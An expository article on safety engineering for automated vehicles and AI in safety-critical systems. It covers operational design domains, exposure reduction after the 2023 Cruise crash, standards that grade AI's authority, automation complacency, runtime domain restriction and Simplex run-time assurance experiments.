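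An operator also has to compare the ODD with the place where the vehicle will work, which ISO calls the target operational domain. In ASAM's example, a vehicle that cannot handle cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow is not allowed to drive itself in a city that has all four. Its top speed of 50 km/h in 60 km/h traffic would not by itself rule it out, provided that it can cope with the faster vehicles around it.

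A specification also needs a rule for what it leaves out. Shakeri assumes that a specification which does not mention an attribute permits all its values. ASAM lets the author choose, but recommends the opposite default for the specification as a whole, so that anything not mentioned is outside the ODD. ASAM's default is clearly better for a safety restriction, because a forgotten line then makes the system somewhat less useful, whereas under Shakeri's it could let the system operate in an untested condition.

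Here is a short ODD, invented for illustration, for a driverless shuttle on a university campus:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Route | One mapped 3 km loop | All other roads |
| Junctions | Signal-controlled junctions and marked crossings | Roundabouts, level crossings |
| Surface | Dry or wet asphalt | Snow, ice, standing water |
| Weather | Rain up to 5 mm per hour, visibility of at least 100 m | Heavier rain, snowfall, denser fog |
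| Light | Daylight, street lighting | Unlit darkness |
| Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, buses | Lorries over 7.5 tonnes |
| Shuttle speed | Up to 20 km/h | Anything faster |

*Conditional rule: in rain above 2 mm per hour, no faster than 12 km/h. Default: anything not listed is excluded.*

The operator can enforce some of these limits before the shuttle sets off, because the route is fixed and staff can check the forecast. But a lorry driver who ignores the campus ban can take the shuttle out of its ODD even if the shuttle does nothing unusual, and the shuttle then has to detect this and respond.

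### Rare combinations inside the domain

Critics object that most exclusions deal with one attribute at a time, while conditions occur in combination. A domain with ten attributes and four possible values for each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Excluding the worst value of every attribute removes 94% of them, but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 remain. The shuttle's ODD permits low sun, wet asphalt and a cyclist in a reflective jacket, but together they might produce enough glare to hide the cyclist from the camera.

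A dangerous combination of conditions can be too rare to show up in tests but still common enough to hurt someone. If three independent conditions each occur 2% of the time, all three coincide for one hour in 125,000. A test programme of 20,000 hours would probably miss that combination, but a fleet of 200 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would encounter it for almost five hours a year. Real conditions are often linked, as rain and early darkness are in a northern winter, so some combinations occur far more often than they would if the conditions were independent.

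The list of attributes is also incomplete. ASAM cites a British specification which accepts that no such list can be exhaustive, and Shakeri notes that some taxonomies might include asphalt type while others omit it as too detailed. A restrictive default formally excludes unlisted conditions from the ODD, but this gives no protection if the vehicle cannot sense the condition, such as smoke when the vehicle has no smoke detector.

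Defenders of the approach answer partly with scenario-based testing. Under ISO 34503, the developer uses the operational design domain (ODD) to generate test scenarios and adds the behaviour of other road users, including bad behaviour. The developer then refines each scenario until it has concrete values. Some scenarios lie inside the ODD, some on its boundary and some outside, so the tests also show whether the system activates and deactivates when it should. The developer must then compare the whole set of scenarios with the ODD to see which parts of it the tests have missed.

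If testers suspect that most failures involve no more than three conditions at once, they can cover every possible trio of values instead of running all 59,049 combinations. This example has 3,240 such trios, and each test contains 120 of them, so a well-chosen set of fewer than a hundred tests can include them all. This method is good for finding combinations that fail every time but poor for finding one that fails one time in fifty, because the system would probably pass the single test. A value such as "wet asphalt" also covers many different surfaces, and the test uses only one of them.

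The other answer is to define the domain in finer detail. An article in the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International proposes dividing an ODD into road segments that resemble one another closely enough for analysts to recognise the patterns that lead to crashes. On the shuttle's loop, low sun might matter only in the evening on the west-facing stretch. Conditional rules can then exclude a dangerous combination without excluding each condition on its own. If the sun is low for 5% of the operating time and the road is wet for 10%, independently, banning operation in either condition removes 14.5% of that time, while banning it only when both occur together removes 0.5%.

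Dividing the operating conditions into finer categories leaves less test data for each one. If developers split 30,000 hours of testing across 30 road segments, each with 20 combinations of weather and light, they have an average of 50 hours for each of the 600 categories. They can pool data from similar categories, but then they have to justify treating them as similar. Each extra rule also adds a boundary for the vehicle to detect and may contradict an existing rule, which is why ASAM wants automatic checks for inconsistencies.

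Neither answer deals with a combination of conditions that nobody has thought to describe. Geographical limits handle this problem better than limits on weather or light, because they exclude everything on the forbidden roads, whether or not anyone has listed it. A shuttle that repeats the same 3 km thousands of times during testing will also encounter most of the route's fixed peculiarities, including those the taxonomy doesn't name. The case for a restricted domain is therefore much stronger for a fixed route than for "all motorways in dry weather", which covers a far larger and less familiar range of situations.

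### Three ways to reduce exposure

An operator can exclude a dangerous situation, reduce the time each vehicle spends in it, or put fewer vehicles on the road. People call all three "reducing exposure", but the last does not change the exposure class in ISO 26262.

That class depends on how one vehicle spends its operating time. According to the consultancy Kugler Maag, analysts often assume that a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. Standard tables list typical values, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* mentions those of the German car industry association. A vehicle with a restricted domain, however, needs its own estimate.

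Suppose each of a fleet's 200 driverless taxis operates for 3,000 hours a year, including 450 in rain after dark. In those conditions, the network makes one harmful mistake per 10,000 hours. The taxis stay parked during any hours the operator removes.

| Measure | Rain after dark, per taxi | Share of operating time | Class | Harmful mistakes per year, whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 450 of 3,000 hours | 15% | E4 | 9 |
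| Exclude rain after dark | 0 of 2,550 hours | 0% | E0 | 0 |
| Limit it to 90 hours | 90 of 2,640 hours | 3.4% | E3 | 1.8 |
| Halve all operating hours | 225 of 1,500 hours | 15% | E4 | 4.5 |
| Halve the fleet | 450 of 3,000 hours | 15% | E4 | 4.5 |

Complete exclusion is hard to achieve. If unexpected showers catch each taxi on the road for five hours a year, the share is 0.2% and the class is E2, with one harmful mistake in the fleet every ten years. Cutting hours works only if the operator cuts the dangerous ones, as the third and fourth rows show. Halving the fleet halves the expected harm but doesn't make passengers in the remaining taxis any safer.

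The word "exposure" causes some confusion among engineers too. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), a paper on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), notes that ISO 21448 takes the term from ISO 26262 but also describes it as the probability of encountering triggering conditions. Excluding one misleading road sign from a route would lower that probability but barely change the time spent in any broad driving situation. The number of vehicles in service affects neither quantity.

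In August 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, to halve its active fleet of driverless taxis after a crash in San Francisco. At about 10 p.m. on 17 August, one of the taxis had entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire truck on an emergency call. The taxi's passenger had injuries that Cruise described as not severe. The DMV sought a limit of 50 driverless vehicles by day and 150 at night until it had finished its investigation and Cruise had taken corrective action.

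Fortune (2023) reported the halving of Cruise's fleet as an order. However, the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision* uses the word "requested", and KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports that Cruise agreed to it. The DMV also had the stronger power to suspend or revoke the company's permits.

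Halving the fleet did not change the conditions that led to the crash with the fire truck. According to Cruise's account in KQED, buildings hid the junction's side street, and the fire truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The taxi braked but could not avoid the collision. Cruise counted more than 168,000 encounters with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023, or about 24,000 a month. With half as many taxis used in the same way, there would be about 12,000 encounters a month, but each would be as risky as before.

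Reducing the fleet was still a reasonable first response. The DMV did not yet know which weakness had caused the crash, so it could not name the conditions to exclude, and a smaller fleet reduces the harm from every weakness. It also causes less disruption. San Francisco complained that Cruise's cars were interfering with emergency crews, buses, street workers and general traffic. The day before the crash, the city had asked state regulators to pause a decision that let Cruise expand. Fortune reported that the city objected to expansion without limits on area, service hours and fleet size. These limits roughly match the three ways of reducing exposure.

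California's regulators can now restrict driverless vehicles more selectively. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the department limit the size of a fleet, where and how fast it drives, and in what weather, when public safety requires it. Local emergency officials can also declare a temporary exclusion zone, and manufacturers have two minutes after receiving the message to direct their vehicles to leave. Such a zone keeps driverless cars away from a fire, but it might not have prevented the 2023 collision, because the truck was still on its way to the emergency when it reached the junction.

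## The case for keeping AI out of safety decisions

A driverless taxi confined to well-tested streets still decides when to brake. Some engineers would restrict the AI's role instead of where it operates. In their designs, the AI may advise, optimise or detect, but a conventional system or a person makes every decision that could injure someone. As with a torque limiter, the safety argument then does not depend on the network.

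In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki took an early, moderate version of this position on machine learning in vehicle software. They accepted machine learning for individual components such as a pedestrian detector, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. They advised against end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into steering commands and leave a safety analyst no separate components to examine. Later schemes also grade how directly the AI may influence the safety decision.

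### Inside or outside the safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full, sorts AI into usage levels. Here they are with invented examples from a factory robot:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make automated decisions | Stops the arm when it sees a person |
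| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, unable to make automated decisions | Diagnoses wear in the emergency stop |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development, for a function that can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions | Helps engineers to tune the stopping distance |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Plans the arm's path |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Counts finished parts on a separate computer |

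A second scale describes how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II requires additional methods, which engineers can find, to reduce the risk sufficiently. No such methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models usually belong in Class II or III, although the software libraries they run on may be Class I.

Whether a use is acceptable depends on both scales. TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C, so a network that nobody can verify may count parts but not plan the arm's path. A Class II network may run at any level if it meets suitable extra requirements. AI that keeps learning during operation may run only at level D.

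It may seem harsh to treat level C so strictly, since a separate safety system still protects people. But that system sometimes fails, and the AI can affect how often anyone needs it:

hazardous events per year = demands on the safety system per year × probability that it fails on demand

Keeping AI out of safety decisions doesn't remove the need to limit what it does elsewhere. Suppose a chemical reactor has a conventional cut-out that switches off the heating at a fixed temperature and fails once in 1,000 demands. Under the old controller, the reactor reaches that temperature once in ten years, so the cut-out fails to prevent overheating once in 10,000 years. An AI that optimises yield runs the reactor hotter and reaches the limit once a year. Overheating now occurs once in 1,000 years, even though the AI doesn't control the cut-out.

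TR 5469 only describes methods, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, the first part will cover AI inside safety functions and conventional functions that keep an AI-controlled system safe. The second part will give guidance, and the third will give examples. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

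Security agencies have taken a firmer position on operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these environments. A plant that follows this advice could still use a language model to summarise alarms or draft a maintenance plan, but it would leave safety actions, such as opening a relief valve, to a conventional controller.

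### How much control the software has

The US military standard for system safety, *MIL-STD-882E*, uses the same idea to set how much work developers must do. According to the standard, nobody can estimate a software function's probability of failure from historical data, as engineers do for hardware. Analysts instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the software's control category, which runs from 1 (autonomous) to 5 (no safety impact). This gives a criticality index that determines how thoroughly developers must examine the software. On all three scales (severity, control category and criticality), 1 is the most serious, whereas in ISO 26262 a higher severity number is worse.

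The grading works for equipment other than weapons. Suppose a network reads a hospital patient's vital signs and calculates the flow rate for a sedative pump. Too much sedative can stop the patient's breathing, so the severity is catastrophic in every row:

| Role of the same network | Control category | Criticality index | Required work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the pump, and nothing else can intervene in time | 1, autonomous | 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
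| Sets the pump, but an independent breathing monitor can stop it in time | 2, semi-autonomous | 1 | The same |
| Recommends a rate that a nurse must enter, with a fixed dose limit and an independent breathing monitor as further protection | 3, redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | The same, without the analysis of code |

Moving from action to advice lowers the control category by two and the criticality index by one. The second row shows that even a useful safeguard doesn't reduce the required work on its own when the accident could be fatal. The nurse alone would not justify category 3 either, because that category requires several independent protective mechanisms for each hazardous condition.

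A system that only gives advice can still fall in category 2. If the network's alarm is the only warning that the patient has stopped breathing, an error in it lets an accident happen as surely as a wrong pump command would. Category 4 covers information that helps an operator decide but that nobody has to act on to avoid an accident, so a sedative dose is too critical for it.

Dropping one index matters a great deal for a neural network, according to *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), by the US Navy safety engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam. The usual verification methods fit trained networks badly, so the developers of an AI function would probably be unable to complete the code analysis that index 1 requires. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that, until better analysis exists, the most effective way to gain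 confidence is to make the AI less important to safety. For catastrophic hazards, they consider category 3 the best that software can reach if it controls dangerous hardware or supplies critical information.

They propose that developers first ask whether conventional code could do the job, perhaps after dividing the problem into simpler cases. If the function needs AI, developers should document whether a person or conventional technology can check it. The lower index still requires an analysis of the design, and one of their open questions is what such an analysis means when even the developer barely understands how the network works.

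The standard allows developers to skip the work for index 1, but they must then record the software's contribution to the risk as high, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. If they skip the work for index 2, the recorded risk is serious, one step lower. The current edition dates from 2012 and was amended in 2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 a technical group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and the Defense Department was considering whether to revise it or adopt a civilian one.

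### Aviation's levels of authority

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also grades AI by its relationship with the person using it. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, describes four levels, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* gives the subdivisions:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions |
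| 1 | Assists a person (1A), including with decisions (1B) |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with a person |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement at the time; a person can override it (3A) or cannot (3B) |

These levels describe authority. EASA considers safety impact separately, much as the military standard combines control with severity. In Halldale, EASA says its proposed rules initially limit how critical an AI system may be and do not allow it to keep learning in service, though developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. Limited authority therefore does not qualify an AI system for every function on an aircraft.

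EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025, in notice NPA 2025-07. The specifications respond to the EU's AI Act and set out general requirements. EASA planned a second notice in 2026 to connect them to existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the first notice also allows for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a ten-week consultation on technical guidance that covers Level 3 for the first time, including operations with no person present.

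EASA may publish guidance on AI systems long before it approves them. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, tells Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Levels 2 or 3A before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050. Mitchell advises training organisations to concentrate on Level 1 for now.

In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the sole decision-makers. It warns against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority where safety is critical. This would exclude most of what Level 2 is for. EASA is more permissive and allows the AI to act if a person can oversee it effectively. The disagreement is about whether a person overseeing the AI protects passengers nearly as well as a person making the decision. That question is hard to answer for people who only watch, because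 the same doubt applies even to people who approve the AI's advice.

### When advice becomes a decision

An operator who has seen hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them, and an AI that is only meant to advise then makes most of the decisions in practice. Suppose one in 1,000 of the network's dose recommendations for the sedative pump is dangerous, and an attentive nurse catches 95% of the dangerous ones. One dangerous dose then gets through in every 20,000 recommendations. If the nurse comes to trust the network and catches only 20%, one gets through in every 1,250.

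A more accurate network can make this worse. At 20 recommendations per shift, the nurse sees a dangerous one about every 50 shifts. If a new version makes a tenth as many mistakes, the nurse sees one about every 500 shifts and has even less reason to look for it. If the nurse then catches only 20% of them, one recommendation in 12,500 is dangerous and gets through, which is more than the attentive nurse let through with the less accurate network. The figures are invented, so they show only that the loss of attention can outweigh the gain in accuracy, not that it usually does.

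EASA warns that people may trust AI too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. One of its questions for regulators is whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A person can also overrule the AI when it is right. In an example from TR 5469, a driver who doesn't know about black ice takes over because the automated car seems to be driving too carefully.

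Some AI advice can affect safety without reaching the person who should check it. Aviation authorities might use AI to decide which safety reports their staff read first, one of the uses that EASA expects soon. If the AI ranks an important report last, staff may not open it for weeks. No one will have approved the mistake, because staff will have seen only the reports at the top of the list.

Developers also have a reason to call a function advisory, since a lower category means less work. Under the EU's AI Act, whether an AI system counts as a safety component helps determine whether it is classified as high-risk. A 2026 amendment is meant to restrict that term to AI that could harm people's health and safety or property. This test concerns possible effects, so a manufacturer probably can't avoid it just by calling a dangerous function advisory.

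Defenders of restricted roles can accept all this and reply that the problem is careless grading. EASA suggests a test for AI tools in aviation organisations. A tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output without that check, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. By this test, a sedative recommendation that the nurse merely confirms no longer counts as advice, and the hospital should assess the network as though it controlled the pump.

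They can also make the check more independent. The nurse could enter a dose before seeing the network's, and a second nurse could resolve any large difference between the two. This takes time, and it works only if the nurse can calculate a good dose unaided, a skill that may fade if the network normally does the calculation. TR 5469 suggests giving the supervisor another tool, such as a simulation that shows the likely outcome of each option.

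The most reliable response is to avoid depending on the nurse alone. *MIL-STD-882E* advises against relying only on procedures, training, signs or protective equipment when an accident could be catastrophic or critical. A fixed dose limit catches a lethal recommendation even if a complacent nurse misses it. It can't detect a dose that is normal for most patients but dangerous for this one, so the breathing monitor still matters. In the strongest version of this approach, the last line of defence depends on neither the AI nor human vigilance.

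### When perception is the safety function

That version assumes that a conventional safeguard exists. Reactor temperature is a single number that a simple device can compare with a limit. But to avoid a pedestrian, a car must interpret its sensor data, which is the task engineers needed a neural network for in the first place. Nagy and Sivapragasam note that in many applications the AI may be the only system that reviews the data, which makes category 3 hard to reach. TR 5469 likewise accepts that a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example when the decisions are highly complex.

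Engineers can sometimes redesign the task so that conventional code can do the check. In the Navy engineers' fictional test case, walking robots deliver hazardous packages, and a neural network recognises each recipient from the side. Delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. A remote operator could confirm the match through the robot's camera, but the same image might mislead the operator too. If the recipient instead had to present an electronic key, conventional code could check it, and the network would only have to guide the robot to roughly the right place.

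A slow vehicle may not need to recognise pedestrians to stop for them. At 20 km/h, with the delay and braking assumed earlier, the campus shuttle stops in about 5.4 metres. A laser scanner and a few lines of code could stop it for any solid object in its path within six or seven metres, whether that object is a child or a bin. The AI could still plan the route and slow the shuttle early for people near the kerb. The shuttle would sometimes stop for a branch, which is annoying but tolerable at that speed.

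The same rule fails on a motorway. At 130 km/h, the car needs about 127 metres to stop, and at that range a simple detector may mistake an overhead sign or a car parked beyond a bend for an obstacle in the lane. Braking hard each time would endanger the traffic behind. A rule insensitive enough to avoid these false alarms will miss some real obstacles. TR 5469 describes a similar trade-off for limits on an AI's output, which can be so tight that the AI only duplicates the limiter and adds nothing.

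AI can also serve as an additional layer of protection. TR 5469 assigns level C to AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. A factory could fit a camera network that slows a robot arm when someone approaches, while a conventional light curtain still stops the arm if the person comes too close. The network can prevent some emergency stops, and if it misses someone, the light curtain provides the same protection as before. The factory must not then move the light curtain closer to the arm, however well the cameras seem to work, because that would make the network part of the safety function.

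In a car at motorway speed, a network that brakes for pedestrians can be an extra layer of protection only while an attentive driver or another adequate safeguard provides the basic protection. Without one, the network makes safety decisions, and its makers have to justify it at level A1, whatever they call it. EASA accepts that some AI applications improve safety in ways that conventional methods could not, so a manufacturer that keeps AI out entirely may also give up protection that nothing else can provide.

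## The case for limits that change during operation

Engineers who favour limits that change during operation argue that a fixed limit, set for the worst conditions, restricts the vehicle more than necessary in all others. They would tighten the limits only when the weather, the road or the vehicle's own condition gets worse. They accept that this complicates the safety argument, because the vehicle must measure the conditions and choose the right limit.

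### One limit for each set of conditions

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much a single worst-case limit can cost. They examined Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Its rule for following another car assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind is still accelerating and then brakes only weakly. If both cars start at speed v, the safe gap is:

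gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2 × b(rear)) − v² / (2 × b(front))

Here ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b(rear) is the weakest braking that the rear car may manage, and b(front) is the strongest braking of the car in front. Koopman and colleagues worked out the gap at 90 km/h with a response time of half a second. These are their results behind a car that can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²):

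| Braking available to the rear car | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1 g, as on a good dry road | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 to 0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g, as on ice | 695.3 m |

A car with one limit for all these conditions would have to stay nearly 700 metres behind the car ahead, even in July. If every car did so, a motorway lane at 90 km/h would carry about 130 cars an hour, compared with about 2,000 with gaps of 40.5 metres.

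Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into micro-ODDs, each with narrow bounds on factors such as slope, grip and speed. Engineers calculate the worst case within each micro-ODD, and the vehicle switches between them as conditions change. A common situation, such as driving at 54 to 56 mph on a flat, dry, divided highway, warrants a small micro-ODD with a finely tuned limit. Rare situations can share a large, very cautious one, since working out the best speed for every icy hill would gain little. Defensive micro-ODDs cover a vehicle that events have forced out of its ODD, and most of these would bring it to a stop.

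The division lets engineers prove that the gap is safe within each micro-ODD, but it is then uncertain whether the vehicle has selected the one that matches the road. A proof also covers only the events the engineers considered. Koopman and colleagues found that the original formula compares where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision while both are still braking. This can occur if the rear car is faster and has better brakes. Koopman and colleagues added a term to cover this case.

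Conditions can also change during a manoeuvre. Suppose a car at 90 km/h reacts after half a second, brakes at 6 m/s² for 30 metres and then reaches ice, where it can brake at only 1 m/s². It needs about 175 metres to stop, compared with 65 on dry asphalt. A limit proved for dry asphalt gives no protection here, so roads that may have patches of ice need another micro-ODD, and the car has to enter it before reaching the ice.

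### When part of the vehicle fails

The vehicle's own condition can worsen as well. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a 2018 thesis at the University of Waterloo, proposed that an automated vehicle should keep a description of its ODD in its software and shrink it when a component fails. The smaller set is the restricted operational domain. During development, engineers record which capabilities each part of the ODD requires. If R(x) stands for the capabilities required in conditions x, and C for those that still work, then:

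restricted domain = all x in the ODD for which every capability in R(x) is also in C

*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020), a survey of such designs, describes how the parts work together:

1. Health monitors check the vehicle's components and report what has failed or weakened.
2. A domain manager uses these reports to work out the current restrictions.
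3. A domain monitor checks whether the vehicle is operating within them.
4. A supervisor selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

Suppose a car has a long-range radar that detects obstacles at 200 metres. Without the radar, its other sensors detect them reliably at 60 metres in dry weather and 40 metres in rain. The highest speed at which the car can stop within its detection range r follows from the stopping-distance formula:

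v = −bτ + √(b²τ² + 2br)

With a delay τ of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration b of 6 m/s² on a dry road or 4 m/s² on a wet one, the restrictions might look like this:

| State of the car | Detection range | Highest permitted speed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works, dry road | 200 m | 130 km/h, the function's normal limit | Continue |
| Long-range radar failed, dry road | 60 m | 86 km/h | Slow down and finish the trip |
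| Long-range radar failed, rain | 40 m | 58 km/h | Leave the motorway at the next exit |
| Only short-range sensors left, dry road | 15 m | 39 km/h | Stop on the hard shoulder |

In the third case, the car has to leave the motorway because a second rule, also hypothetical, bars it from driving there below 60 km/h. No speed satisfies both rules, so the restricted domain now excludes all motorway driving in rain.

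A fixed limit that allowed for a radar failure would hold the car to 86 km/h on every dry trip, adding about 47 minutes over 200 km. With a changing limit, only the occasional trip with a broken radar takes longer. But the protection is slightly weaker, because the radar may fail while the car is travelling at 130 km/h. Slowing to 86 km/h at 3 m/s² takes about four seconds, and during that time the car could not stop in time for an obstacle it first detects at 60 metres.

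Mut, of the German Aerospace Center's Institute for AI Safety and Security, distinguishes what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. In one of Mut's examples, a vehicle can brake with a force of up to 3 kilonewtons, but a third party has set an operational design domain (ODD) that relies on no more than 2. If a fault reduces the maximum braking force to 2.5 kilonewtons, the ODD need not change, but if a fault reduces it to 1.5, the ODD must shrink. With this reserve of braking force, the vehicle doesn't have to change its limits after every minor fault.

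The 2020 survey criticises designers who treat monitoring as an extra layer on top of the driving system. It argues that a vehicle should also be able to adapt its ordinary tactical decisions to its remaining capabilities. A car with a weak radar could then keep a longer gap or avoid overtaking, long before a supervisor has to order an emergency stop.

### What it takes to continue or to stop

Continuing to drive after a fault demands more from the vehicle than stopping, so the choice between them affects which hardware the manufacturer must fit. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, studied this effect in a computer model of a hypothetical Level 4 vehicle with eight sensors and ten other components, operating in six urban conditions. They chose the sensor ratings, performance thresholds and costs to demonstrate their method, so the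 results show how the choice of response can matter, but not how much it matters in a real car.

In the model, a vehicle that drives on after a fault must retain 70% of its reference perception performance, while one that only has to reach a safe stop needs 50%. Ferreira and Fallahi first required the vehicle to drive on after any sensor fault, and their reference design failed in six cases. The worst occurred in fog after the radars had failed, when the vehicle could no longer measure the speed of traffic ahead well enough. The same design passed once they required only a safe stop after the loss of the cameras, the lidars (laser scanners) or the radars.

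They then removed sensors one at a time. The removals caused 292 additional shortfalls in coverage around the vehicle if it had to drive on after every sensor fault, and 73 if it only had to stop. Even so, the rear camera was the only component the designers could simply leave out, and only under two of the 32 combinations of responses. Merging sensors saved more. The best candidate merged the rear lidar into the front one and cut the modelled lifetime cost by about 5.5%.

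The cost model leaves out towing, recovery and the working time a fleet loses when its vehicles stop. An operator might therefore save on sensors but spend more on towing. The model also does not establish that stopping is safe in every location.

Remote driving shows why the location matters. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD, and a remote operator drives it through over a mobile network. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the automated system was not designed for roadworks. Braking in a straight line is a poor solution. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier simulation of this response on an urban road by several of the same researchers, which found a high probability that a following car would hit the stopped vehicle from behind.

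Brettin and colleagues would therefore allow remote driving only where the vehicle could lose the connection and still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. In their example, the automated system and the remote operator can both drive on a motorway with a limit of 80 km/h. In rain, the automated system may not drive, but the operator may, because the vehicle can still stop itself safely if the connection fails. Neither may drive in snow. The safety argument no longer requires a perfectly reliable mobile network, which no car manufacturer could guarantee.

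This rule removes much of the appeal of remote driving, because the operator cannot simply take over wherever the automated system fails. Brettin and colleagues also acknowledge that a system able to stop the vehicle safely when nobody can take over is in effect a Level 4 system. The manufacturer still has to build such a system, although it needs to perform only this manoeuvre.

### Handing control to a trusted backup

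A vehicle can also change how much authority its AI has from moment to moment. In the Simplex architecture, an unverified AI controller drives while a monitor checks where its commands are taking the vehicle. If the commands become dangerous, switching logic transfers control to a simpler, verified backup. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare Simplex to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and set of brakes, where the student may drive as long as the instructor can still intervene in time.

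"In time" has an exact meaning. Let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the vehicle touches an obstacle. The recoverable set R contains every state from which the backup can stay out of U:

R = {x : starting from x, the backup keeps the vehicle outside U at all later times, for every disturbance considered}

At each check, the AI may keep control for another period Δ only if both of these conditions hold:

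Reach(x, AI, [0, Δ]) ∩ U = ∅

Reach(x, AI, Δ) ⊆ R

Reach(x, AI, [0, Δ]) is the set of states the vehicle could pass through during the period with the AI in control, and Reach(x, AI, Δ) is the set of states it could be in when the period ends. The first condition rules out a collision before the next check. The second ensures that the backup can still rescue the vehicle at that check.

The campus shuttle described earlier drives at 20 km/h and stops in about 5.4 metres. Its backup only brakes, so for a stationary obstacle the recoverable set contains all states in which the gap is at least 5.4 metres. Checks run every tenth of a second, and the shuttle travels about 0.6 metres in that time, so the switching logic must start the backup once the gap has shrunk to about 6 metres. A monitor that checked only for collisions within the next half second would not start the backup until the gap was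 2.8 metres, when even a perfect backup could not prevent the impact.

The general name for this approach is run-time assurance. The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it to keep an aircraft's behaviour within safe bounds when one of the aircraft's functions is too complex to verify by the usual methods. Musau and colleagues list several aerospace applications of Simplex, including a simulated satellite that learns to dock. A designer who uses run-time assurance still has to find out how often the backup intervenes on a particular aircraft and whether those interventions work.

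### Racing experiments

Musau and colleagues measured both on a one-tenth-scale racing car, mostly in simulation. Their AI was a network that steers from camera images, trained to imitate a program that keeps the car in the middle of an empty track. They also tested a conventional path follower and a conventional gap follower, which steers towards the widest opening. The backup was a cautious version of the gap follower that drove at no more than 0.3 metres per second and stopped if an obstacle came within half a metre.

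Twenty times a second, the monitor calculated every position the car could reach in the next second if it held its current command. If that region overlapped a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the backup took over. The original controller regained control only after 30 consecutive safe checks, or 1.5 seconds. The experiment covered twelve combinations of speed, obstacles and number of opponents, with five one-minute runs of each:

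| Controller | Runs with a collision, no switching | Runs with a collision, with switching |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Path follower | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Switching prevented most of the network's collisions but made the gap follower worse. With switching, the gap follower had ten collisions, all against two opponents at a set speed of 0.5 metres per second. It had none in those conditions without switching. The backup may have got in the opponents' way because it was slower than their 0.5 metres per second. Whatever the cause, an unverified backup can introduce new hazards.

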